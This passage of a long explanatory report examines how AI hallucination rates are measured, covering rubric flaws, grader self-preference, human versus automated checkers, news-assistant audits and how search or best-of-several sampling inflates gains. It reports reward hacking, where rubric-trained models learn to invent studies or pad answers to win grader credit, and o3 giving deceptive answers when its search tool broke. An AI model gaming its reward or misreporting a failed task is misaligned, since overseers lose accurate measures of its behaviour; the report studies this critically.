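- **A missing criterion.** Criterion 4 requires a study but not a real one, so only criterion 6 can penalize the invented trial. Without criterion 6, Model B would score 100% and Model A 47%.
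- **Too small a penalty.** Model B loses three points for its false statements but gains four for the invented trial alone. Criterion 6 would need a weight above 9 for Model A to win, nearly twice the weight of the most important fact in the answer.
- **All-or-nothing marks.** Model A names two of the three warning signs and gets no points for them. Criterion 6 works the same way, so ten false statements cost no more than one.

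A grader without a search tool might not detect that the Harmon trial is invented. If it also made the same error about aspirin as the rubric writer, it would give Model B full marks.

### The same faults in real rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues publish a sample rubric with a criterion based on an error in the question. The question is about the solubility of boric acid and includes a request to explain how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. This is not a chemical term, and is probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence about boric acid that doesn't mention them, but the model-written rubric assigns 4 of its 24 positive points to an explanation of how immulcifiers could modify solubility, with an example. A model could therefore lose those points by pointing out the mistake and would earn them by inventing an explanation.

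Penalties for falsehood also tend to be small. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a collection of model-written rubrics. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the grader to check whether the answer is true carried 3.6%. For HealthBench's physician-written criteria, the figures were 76.1% and 7.8%. The invented lithium rubric puts 15% of its weight on truth, more than either of these.

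Many model-written criteria also name a topic without giving the correct value. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares generated rubrics with expert ones on three finance benchmarks. Rubrics that a model wrote directly reproduced between 32.5% and 46.4% of the experts' criteria with the right value. When the comparison ignored values, every simple method covered between 47% and 95% of the criteria. A response with a hallucinated margin would satisfy a criterion like "states the company's operating margin."

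When a criterion has several parts, a model grader can be more lenient or stricter than other graders. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a grader credited a criterion that three other models all rejected. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion, although the grader had been instructed to require every part. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that different graders were stricter than human experts, probably because the experts accepted partial fulfillment.

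Adding a middle mark for partial fulfillment may not help. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between graders and humans, measured by macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each mark), was 0.72 to 0.76 with two marks and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that gap arises because random guessing matches a human less often with three options.

### Model-written and expert-written rubrics on the same answers

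Most direct comparisons of model-written and expert-written rubrics concern general quality and don't report a hallucination rate.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found the largest gap between model-written and expert-written rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which humans had already chosen the better one. Experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Graders that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer at most about 58% of the time, and the experts' rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 points. But the researchers had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller.

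*RubricRAG* (2026) compares the scores that answers received under model-written and human-written rubrics. The rank correlation was between 0.33 and 0.55, where 1 would mean that both kinds of rubric ranked the answers in the same order. It was highest when the model writing the rubric was given human-written rubrics for similar questions.

Expert rubrics also differ from one another. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested software that turns recordings of medical visits into clinical notes. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes the software. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians each wrote a rubric and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third. A scoring model ranked ten notes per case under each rubric, and the researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and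 0 for unrelated ones.

For the first four versions of the software, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's. For later versions, tau was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between clinicians and o3. Ignoring ties, two clinicians' rubrics put about three in ten pairs of notes in opposite orders. The median score had by then reached about 95%, which left few differences to rank. Shah and colleagues attribute part of the convergence to this ceiling.

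Their validation test also shows how hard it is to write a rubric that a grader will apply as intended. For a rubric to pass, the scoring model had to rate the clinician's favorite note above their least favorite in every comparison across three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The o3 rubrics did not have to pass this test. They cost about a thousandth as much as the clinicians' rubrics, which is a strong reason to use them where experts can check a sample.

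Language models write better rubrics when they have better information. Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of a small model with different rubrics and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Copies trained with model-written rubrics scored 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answer and 35.9% when it had one. Physician-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, which is too close to 35.9% to show that the model-written ones were better. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) gave the rubric writer retrieved medical evidence instead of a reference answer. In a test of how well rubrics separate better answers from worse ones, its rubrics had a win rate 7.8 points higher than GPT-4o's. Neither result shows how many false criteria the extra information removed.

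### What explicit criteria make possible

A physician can review the lithium rubric and delete the aspirin criterion before anyone uses the rubric to grade an answer. A score from 1 to 10 without a rubric has no written criteria to correct. Grading with a rubric also shows which criteria an answer failed, so a developer can report results on the truth criteria separately from those on completeness and style.

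Rubrics can make graders more accurate too. Gunjal and colleagues took medical answers that practitioners had approved and made a deliberately worse version of each. Graders of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest graders gained the most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less but were still better than none.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) applied 5,633 model-written criteria to pairs of medical answers, one correct and one hallucinated. Criteria that check specific facts were 2.14 times as likely as other criteria to separate the two. This is compatible with the weakness that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. A criterion that contains the correct dose will fail an answer that gives the wrong dose, but a rubric can't catch an invented trial that none of its criteria mention.

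Higher agreement between graders is weak evidence that a rubric is good. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting the disputed parts of rubrics made model graders agree more with one another but not with humans. If the aspirin criterion were worded more clearly, every grader would apply it in the same way and reward the same falsehood.

### Graders that favor their own family

A grader can favor its own answers even when the criteria are explicit. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models answer prompts and grade one another. In one experiment they turned software tests into criteria, so running the code showed whether an answer met them. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when the answer was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio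 was 1.8. GPT-5's ratio exaggerates the problem, because 97% of its verdicts were correct and the ratio compares small error rates.

No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models from different families as the reference. After they adjusted for each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 overstated its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B overstated its own by 10.9. Gemma 3 4B also overstated the scores of two larger Gemma models, by 8.5 and 5.8 points, but GPT-5 understated the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B by 1.5. A developer comparing an old model with a new one therefore can't assume that a grader from its own model family will favor both equally.

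These figures cover all HealthBench criteria. Self-preference was weaker on criteria about accuracy than on those about communication or emergency referrals. But it was stronger on negative criteria, which rubrics often use to penalize false statements.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests whether a rubric reduces models' preference for their own answers. Eight models ranked medical answers with authorship hidden. They favored their own by 1.22 positions with five explicit criteria and by 1.26 with none. Models also ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than models from other families did, but one of those answers was the grader's own, so this doesn't isolate a preference for other models in the family. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote across families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

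### One grader or rubric for both training and testing

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A model trained on the lithium rubric could learn to cite a study in every answer, whether or not one exists. If the developer then tests the model with the same rubric, its score rises from 55% to 85%, partly because it invents studies.

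A flaw in the grader has the same effect. If the grader accepts vague statements as specific ones, training with it makes the model produce more vague statements, and the model's score rises on any test that uses the same grader. Because training makes the grader's error rate differ between the old and new models (differential error), calibrating the grader on the old model's answers would not reveal the problem.

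To measure the effect, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with model-written rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some training runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded them in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the training, applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, its scores for the medical answers rose until the end of training or very near it. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through and then slipped to 0.36. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit at each checkpoint, the share that the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. HealthBench scores, which came from a separate grader, GPT-4.1, also peaked and then lost about a fifth of their gain.

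With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel rejected between 15% and 28% of the new credits, with no upward trend. Some of those rejections may be the panel's mistakes, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did on about 3,200 verdicts per field.

A held-out grader that applies the same rubric still can't detect what the rubric leaves out, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained under GPT-OSS-120B, with and without the medical rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a 1-to-7 scale, before and after training.

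| | Medical test prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

Over the same training, the model's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.21 to 0.31, while the panel's rating of factual correctness fell. HealthBench scores answers against physicians' criteria, which the model had not trained on.

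The model's factual rating could have fallen even if its hallucination rate per claim stayed flat, because the rating scale counted false claims per answer and the answers to the medical test prompts nearly tripled in length. As the model met more of the criteria that reward added content, the number of false claims in its answers tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not (−0.01). The panel also had instructions to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which counted against the trained model.

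Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score them on HealthBench, so some of their reported gain may come from what the models learned about that grader. This probably doesn't explain all of their results, because their science models also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria each time the grader scores a prompt during training, which makes it harder for a model to earn points with a fixed template. Dropping criteria can't add one that nobody wrote, such as a requirement that cited studies exist.

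Changing both the grader and the rubric gives a better test, but model graders may still share the same errors. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, three human experts reviewed each of 100 samples comparing a rubric-trained model with its original version. Of the model graders, GPT-5-Thinking came closest to the experts' majority preference, agreeing with it 75.3% of the time (kappa 0.44).

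## Human graders and outside evaluators

Most of the experiments described so far treated human verdicts as the truth. But people miss hallucinations and flag true claims, so a human grader has a sensitivity and a specificity like any other grader. Both depend on who the graders are, how much time they have, what they may look up and how the researchers handle disagreements.

### What affects a human verdict

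Experts can misjudge claims that are hard to check. For *DeepFact* (2026), specialists in fields such as control theory and public health proposed research questions on topics they had published on. AI research tools wrote a long report on each question, and each specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident about and checked 40 important or risky claims in each. The specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims whose verdicts the researchers already knew, even though their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

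Adding more specialists would improve accuracy slowly. If every verdict were a choice between true and false and the specialists erred independently, a majority vote of three would be right about 66% of the time. *DeepFact* describes such panels as impractical because few people share the same narrow expertise.

Experts also disagree about news. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, experts judged whether individual claims were true. Their agreement on the test set was 0.39 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.51) by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

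Annotators who aren't allowed to search can often check only whether a claim is faithful to the evidence they are given. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators audited automatic labels on 300 claims and had to ignore their own knowledge and the web. Even so, the kappa between them was only 0.50 to 0.64, depending on the type of label. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from VeriScore, an automated fact-checker, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. They therefore judged about a third of these apparent hallucinations to be false flags.

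Supplied evidence can also hide mistakes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators read each answer, inspected candidate evidence and recorded the passage behind each verdict. Two other people later relabeled 50 of the claims using those passages, and both of their labels matched the original for 94% of the claims. This check would reveal a misread passage, but probably not an unreliable source or a better page that nobody had found. The original labels cost about $7.50 per claim, so the 520 human labels in the earlier PPI++ example would cost about $3,900.

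Testers often hide which model wrote an answer so that graders' expectations don't affect the verdict, although graders can still recognize a model by a distinctive style. Style can also mislead graders who don't know which model they are reading. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier research in which the assertiveness of an answer skewed how many factual errors people perceived. If confident wording hides errors from people, human graders could give a new model a lower hallucination rate just because it sounds more confident.

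Seeing the automated verdict first may also lead annotators to look for evidence that confirms it, which would raise agreement without making the annotator or the automated grader more accurate. The human who checked Claude's labels for LongFact++ searched for evidence without seeing them, so the 84% agreement is more informative than it would be if that person had seen the labels first.

Agreement also depends on how researchers handle disputes. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims in peer reviews, compared its automated labels with a consensus that human annotators reached through discussion. With four possible labels, the two matched on 90.3% of 300 claims (kappa 0.87). The differences tended to involve partial support, which the annotators had also needed to discuss before they agreed. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual hallucination benchmark, a "neutral" label caused most of the disagreements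 between annotators.

Some researchers delete disputed verdicts. For its human evaluation, *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark for automated fact-checking, discarded annotations whose scores differed by more than one point. This makes the remaining verdicts look more reliable. If annotators agree on 80 of 100 claims and the researchers drop 15 of the 20 disputed ones, agreement rises from 80% to 94% without any improvement in the grading.

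### ClinHallu: two medical annotators and an automated judge

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on 7,031 questions about medical images. Models answer in three steps: they describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and combine the two into a conclusion. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, compares each step with a reference version and marks it as hallucinated or not. The tested model receives the reference versions of earlier steps before it writes the step under test, so that an early mistake doesn't spread.

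Two annotators with medical backgrounds, both from the researchers' own group, independently labeled a 10% sample. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and their average agreement with the automated judge, with kappa in brackets.

| Label | Between the annotators | Between annotator and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 96.2% (0.92) | 94.0% (0.87) |
| Hallucination in the image description | 93.2% (0.86) | 91.7% (0.83) |
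| Hallucination in the medical knowledge | 91.5% (0.82) | 89.7% (0.79) |
| Hallucination in the reasoning | 91.0% (0.82) | 90.3% (0.81) |

The judge agrees with a person almost as well as a second person does, but the sample seems to have contained unusually many hallucinations. For the reasoning step, the annotators agreed with each other 91.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. These figures imply chance agreement of 50%, so at least one annotator must have flagged about half the items. On the full benchmark, the judge flagged only 9.6% of reasoning steps, averaged over the 11 tested models. Yang and colleagues describe the sample as stratified, and deliberate oversampling of hallucinations would explain the difference. If the judge and the annotators had each flagged 10% of the reasoning steps, the 90.3% agreement between them would correspond to a kappa of only 0.46.

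Two graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and 40 of the false ones repeat errors that many websites have copied from one another, such as the claim that the Golden Gate Bridge held its record until 1981. If a human and an automated grader both rely on those websites, they will pass all 40. If they make no other mistakes, they agree on every claim and kappa is 1, but both measure a hallucination rate of 6% when the true rate is 10%.

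Flawed references could have this effect in ClinHallu. Qwen3.5-Plus, a sibling of the judge, wrote the reference steps from the image and the question. The judge then kept those that had the right format and supported the known answer. A reference that describes the image falsely can pass this filter if it reaches the right conclusion. The judge is instructed to prioritize the image, but if it relied on such a reference, it would mark a correct description as hallucinated. Annotators who worked from the same reference might make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues don't state whether their annotators saw the references or the judge's verdicts.

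The agreement figures also pool all the tested models, so they can't show whether the judge treats them equally. Seven of the 11 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and several of the researchers work at Alibaba. Any favoritism was too weak to put a Qwen model first. Google's Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rates on average.

### Language models with search against human checkers

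SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, popularized the idea that a language model with a search engine can check facts better than people. Jerry Wei and colleagues (a different team from the Wei and colleagues who wrote SimpleQA) published it in 2024 together with LongFact. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes SAFE as splitting an answer into claims, searching for evidence on each, and labeling each one supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

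SAFE's creators reported that it sometimes outperformed non-expert human annotators. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* similarly found that, on pairs of long factual answers, its own fact-checking agent agreed with the correct labels more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that time limits and fatigue may have held the humans back. If so, the result shows that a search agent can beat hurried or tired annotators. That is useful to a developer who would otherwise hire them, but it doesn't establish that the agent can beat a careful fact-checker.

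In such a comparison, the automated grader's results can also vary with its setup, including its search source. In the same study, GPT-4o without the agent scored between 63% and 78%, depending on its prompt and how the researchers extracted its verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search to save money. Its counts of supported facts correlated with the original's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported facts, which determine the hallucination rate, correlated at 0.82. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the two versions count the same number of errors, since one could consistently find twice as many.

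Later tests used experts but have not settled the question. In *DeepFact*, specialists working alone were only 60.8% accurate, which makes them a weak standard for difficult claims. In *NewsBench*, the automated judge agreed only moderately with the experts' final labels, with an average F1 of 0.69 across the two verdicts. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. They concluded that 60% were either correctly flagged or ambiguous. One claim, for example, was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

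After this review, *NewsBench* counts roughly 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts as correct or defensible. Together, the two percentages imply that the experts' labels alone would have supported only about 62%. Part of the increase comes from counting ambiguous claims in the judge's favor. The 85% also doesn't account for hallucinations the judge missed, because it covers only claims the judge flagged.

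A fairer comparison would show the referee both verdicts without revealing which came from a person. It would include disagreements in both directions, along with a sample of claims on which the two graders agreed, because mistakes they share can only be found among those claims.

### How OpenAI checks its own graders

The best-known human check of a laboratory's hallucination grader comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the 75% agreement discussed earlier. The card doesn't give a kappa or the number of claims checked. The 95% interval around 75% would be about 66% to 84% with 100 claims and about 72% to 78% with 1,000.

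The humans in that check judged claims that the grader had already extracted from the answers, so they could find wrong verdicts but not false statements the grader had failed to extract. In the test with planted Wikipedia errors, all of Claude's misses were failures to extract the false statement.

OpenAI's reviewers manually checked the disagreements and favored the grader, but the card doesn't state how many they read or whether they knew which verdict was the grader's. The card includes the prompts for a second grader, the o3 pipeline that checked LongFact and FActScore answers, but doesn't report how often that grader agreed with humans.

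Human reviewers can also check only the answers that a grader failed. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI reports that its staff examined failed answers in an image test about self-harm and found that the grader had wrongly failed some of them. This kind of review can't find errors that the grader missed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) provides less information about its hallucination grader. It reports that, on conversations users had flagged for errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, and its responses contained an error 3% less often. The hallucination section does not identify the grader, give the sample size, or report how often the grader agreed with humans.

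The same card also contains a more useful kind of validation. To test a monitor for misaligned behavior in coding sessions, OpenAI labeled 21 real transcripts as severe and ran the monitor on each one ten times. It caught 205 of 210 (97.6%). On 63 borderline transcripts, it caught 69%. OpenAI thus reports both the monitor's estimated sensitivity and the sample size, and a reader would need the same information to judge a hallucination rate.

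The GPT-5.5 card also reports a separate test on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, in which GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations creates false positives, and that these may affect the two models differently. This is plausible, because a true detail can look invented once the message that contained it has been altered. But the card's hallucination section, where the results favor GPT-5.5, also relies on de-identified conversations and has no similar warning.

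A laboratory's methods also change between reports. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that its graders and datasets change over time, so safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. Less than three weeks after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because the original test had been misconfigured.

### The broadcasters' test of news answers

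The largest outside test discussed here used journalists instead of an automated grader. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?"

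The organizers hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of opinion from fact. They judged each answer by what was known on the day the assistant wrote it. Of 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue.

That 45% includes sourcing problems, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Sourcing was the most common problem, and an answer could fail on it for lacking direct links even if every statement in the answer was true. The table shows the problems separately. Its accuracy column is calculated from the counts in the report's appendix and covers the question about general factual accuracy, not the separate one about direct quotes.

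| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall but had the smallest share of answers with significant factual inaccuracies. However, it had the most answers with seriously inaccurate quotes (59, compared with 8 to 33 for the others), so its advantage might disappear if the two kinds of inaccuracy were combined.

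The choice of questions also affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar death toll had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Some questions, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, asked for a judgment more than a fact.

The study's methodology gives no measure of agreement between journalists. Each broadcaster's team checked all the significant issues its journalists had reported, and the central team then checked them again. These checks were better suited to removing unjustified flags than to finding errors a journalist had missed.

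DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of answers, while the BBC found them in 37%. Both tested in English, so language can't explain the gap, and chance alone is unlikely to produce one that large with roughly 120 shared answers per broadcaster. DW's journalists may have graded more strictly, but the gap could also reflect differences in the tests, because each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, and the BBC's figure includes some additional questions.

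The BBC's figure fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37% in the larger one. The assistants may have improved, but easier questions could also account for part of the drop. EBU notes that the organizers of the larger study had to choose their questions further in advance, so they were less likely to include fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

### Independence of interest, instrument and data

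An evaluator can be independent of a developer in interest, instrument, and data. It is independent in interest if it gains nothing from a good or bad result, in instrument if it uses a different grader from the developer's, and in data if it uses different questions and reference answers.

An outside institute that runs the developer's grader on the developer's prompts is independent only in that it has no stake in the result. It can catch arithmetic mistakes and selective reporting, but it will reproduce any bias in the grader. For example, it would confirm the apparent 16% improvement of the hypothetical model that had only learned to hedge.

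The evaluations in this section combine the three kinds differently:

| Evaluation | Interest | Instrument | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT conversations | Developer of the tested models | Its own grader, with a human check | Prompts based on its own users' conversations |
| Yang and colleagues | Some researchers work for the maker of seven tested models | Judge and references from the same maker | Public medical datasets |
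| EBU and BBC | No assistant among those tested, but a stake in how assistants use news | Journalists | Audience search questions |

The broadcasters had a stake in the results. The foreword to the EBU's report blames AI answers for drawing readers away from publishers and calls for more control over how assistants use news. This doesn't make the journalists' ratings wrong, but it is a reason to have a second group grade some of the same answers.

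Academic testers can also have a stake in the results. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, which reproduces part of a report from the journal *Nature*, describes a test that Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence ran on GPT-5, using open-ended computer-science questions. The institute's own system, OpenScholar, came first with a correctness score of 57%, followed by GPT-5 with web access at 55% and human experts at 54%.

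Public rankings offer a common scale for models from different companies. Vectara, which sells AI search software, ranks models by how often their summaries add details that the source document doesn't support. It grades the summaries with a detection model it developed, so the ranking is independent of the laboratories' graders. But the ranking measures faithfulness to a source document, and a model can do well on it while getting many facts wrong from memory.

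Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which laboratories cite in their own reports. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. The other 29.2% could be wrong answers, refusals or a mix of both. A laboratory that runs such a benchmark itself still has an interest in the result, even though an outside company wrote the questions.

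Outside evaluators usually work with small samples. The broadcasters had about 675 answers per assistant, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points on a rate of 17% if the answers are independent. The real margin is probably wider, because all the answers came from the same 30 questions and an assistant that misunderstood a story could repeat the mistake in its answers to many broadcasters.

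Products also change faster than people can grade them. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters collected answers, but by the time they published in October 2025, the EBU listed a basic version of GPT-5 as the default.

Outsiders who test a consumer product see only its answers. They can't hold the model's weights fixed while changing the search engine, or check whether the company edited its hidden instructions between two tests. Even if the questions had been identical and the journalists had graded consistently, the BBC could not have determined how much of the drop from 51% to 37% came from better models and how much from better search.

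## Search, repeated sampling, prompts and abstention as sources of apparent gains

A developer, unlike an outside evaluator, can keep a model's weights fixed, change one part of the pipeline, and grade the answers again. Such tests show that a hallucination rate can fall by half or more without further training. The rate can also fall because the model writes less or declines more questions.

### Search by the model

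Search helps more on some prompts than on others. The table gives OpenAI's reported percentages of false claims for o3 and gpt-5-thinking, without search (before the arrow) and with it (after the arrow).

| Prompts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts (LongFact) | 5.9 → 4.5 | 1.1 → 0.7 |
| Particular people, places and things (LongFact) | 7.9 → 5.1 | 1.4 → 0.8 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 24.2 → 5.7 | 3.7 → 1.0 |

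Search cut o3's error rate by 24% on broad concepts and by 76% on biographies, probably because biographies consist largely of names and dates that a model can look up on a single web page. A developer that tested only biographies could therefore have reported a 76% reduction in errors just by turning on search.

The new weights also made a large difference. With search off for both models, gpt-5-thinking made 85% fewer errors than o3 on biographies. The reduction would be 96% if gpt-5-thinking had search and o3 did not.

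The way a pipeline reads documents can also affect the hallucination rate. In *FATHOMS-RAG*, Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) wrote 93 questions about eight AI research papers and gave them to the same open models through two retrieval pipelines. The first extracted only text and passed the three most relevant passages to the model. The second also recovered tables and read text inside images. Llama 3.3 70B's hallucination rate, averaged over five types of question, was 54% with the first pipeline and 39% with the second. On questions about images it fell from 64% to 14%, but the published rates imply only 14 such questions, so this is a change from nine hallucinations to two. The second pipeline also had an unusual advantage, because it found the relevant papers using information attached to each question instead of searching for them.

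Turning search off, or breaking it, shows what the policy contributes. In one OpenAI test, the browsing tool failed during the task, and o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish, so the test resembles the training. But the improvement is in the weights, and a comparison with working search would have missed it. In a similar OpenAI test, the search tool was unavailable, and at maximum reasoning effort the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

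Human Progress describes an outside test by Akari Asai in which GPT-5, without internet access, fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o. GPT-5 still got 39% of its citations wrong.

### Search by the grader

In OpenAI's tests with browsing off, the answering models had no web access, but the grader, o3, still looked up each claim. Unlike searches by the answering models, which change the answers, the grader's searches change only the verdicts.

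If a developer adds search to its grader between two releases, the measured hallucination rate can rise or fall even if the answers stay the same, because the grader may catch errors it used to miss and confirm obscure details it used to flag.

When the model and the grader both search, they can rely on the same inaccurate page. Suppose a model without search makes 10 false claims in 100, and the grader catches them all. With search, the model makes only 5 false claims, but it copied 2 of them from a page that the grader also finds, so the grader marks those 2 as correct. The measured rate falls from 10% to 3%, while the true rate falls from 10% to 5%. Human checkers would have to consult other sources to catch the 2 claims the grader missed.

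### Picking one of several answers

A system can also use more computing power on each question by having the model try several times and combining the attempts or choosing among them. ChatGPT's gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with a setting like this, which OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute. OpenAI treated the ordinary model's safety results as a good guide to the Pro setting and did not rerun the tests, so the system card has no separate hallucination rate for Pro.

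A later card reports results with and without parallel compute on another kind of test, multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with parallel compute, scored 81.67%.

Selecting among several answers can lower the error rate without changing the model's weights. Suppose a model always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, never answers 10 of them correctly, and gets the other 20 right half the time. With one answer per question, its error rate is 20%. Suppose the pipeline instead draws four independent answers to each question, and a perfect checker picks a correct one if there is one. The pipeline still fails on the 10 questions the model can't answer, but it fails on each of the 20 uncertain ones only when all four answers are wrong, which happens one time in 16. The error rate falls to 11.3%.

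Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the checker has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, like the grader in the earlier examples, and that its mistakes are independent across answers. If the pipeline shows the user the first answer that the checker passes, or the first answer if it passes none, the true error rate is 14.0%.

The measured rate depends on who grades the test:

| | True error rate | Measured by the same grader | Measured by a second grader |
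|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Best of four | 14.0% | 4.7% | 15.5% |

If the developer also uses the checker to grade the test, the checker flags an answer only when it has already rejected all four. A real reduction of 30% is then measured as 76%. With a second grader that has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes, the measured reduction is 23%. The inflation would be smaller if the model repeated the same falsehood four times and the checker gave it the same verdict each time.

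Developers can also select among test runs and settings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate was first 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore 66% lower than Sol's using the higher figures and 79% lower using the lower ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. That is a large variation for a rate near 4%, since 2 points is about half of it. OpenAI also said it had made fixes to give its best estimates.

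A disclaimer in the announcement says that evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. Choosing the best result favors lucky runs. If a model has a true error rate of 4% at each of five settings, and the developer tests each setting on 500 different questions, the lowest of the five measured rates will be about 3% on average. Using the same questions for every setting would reduce this bias, and reporting the old model's best result too would cancel part of it when the two models are compared. Readers can't estimate the bias for Astra because the system card doesn't give the number of test items, as two Stanford researchers pointed out to Forlini.

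The reasoning setting also affects the size of a real gain. OpenAI found that Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was especially large at very low reasoning settings, so a comparison at one setting may not apply to users of another.

### Prompts, and shorter or vaguer answers

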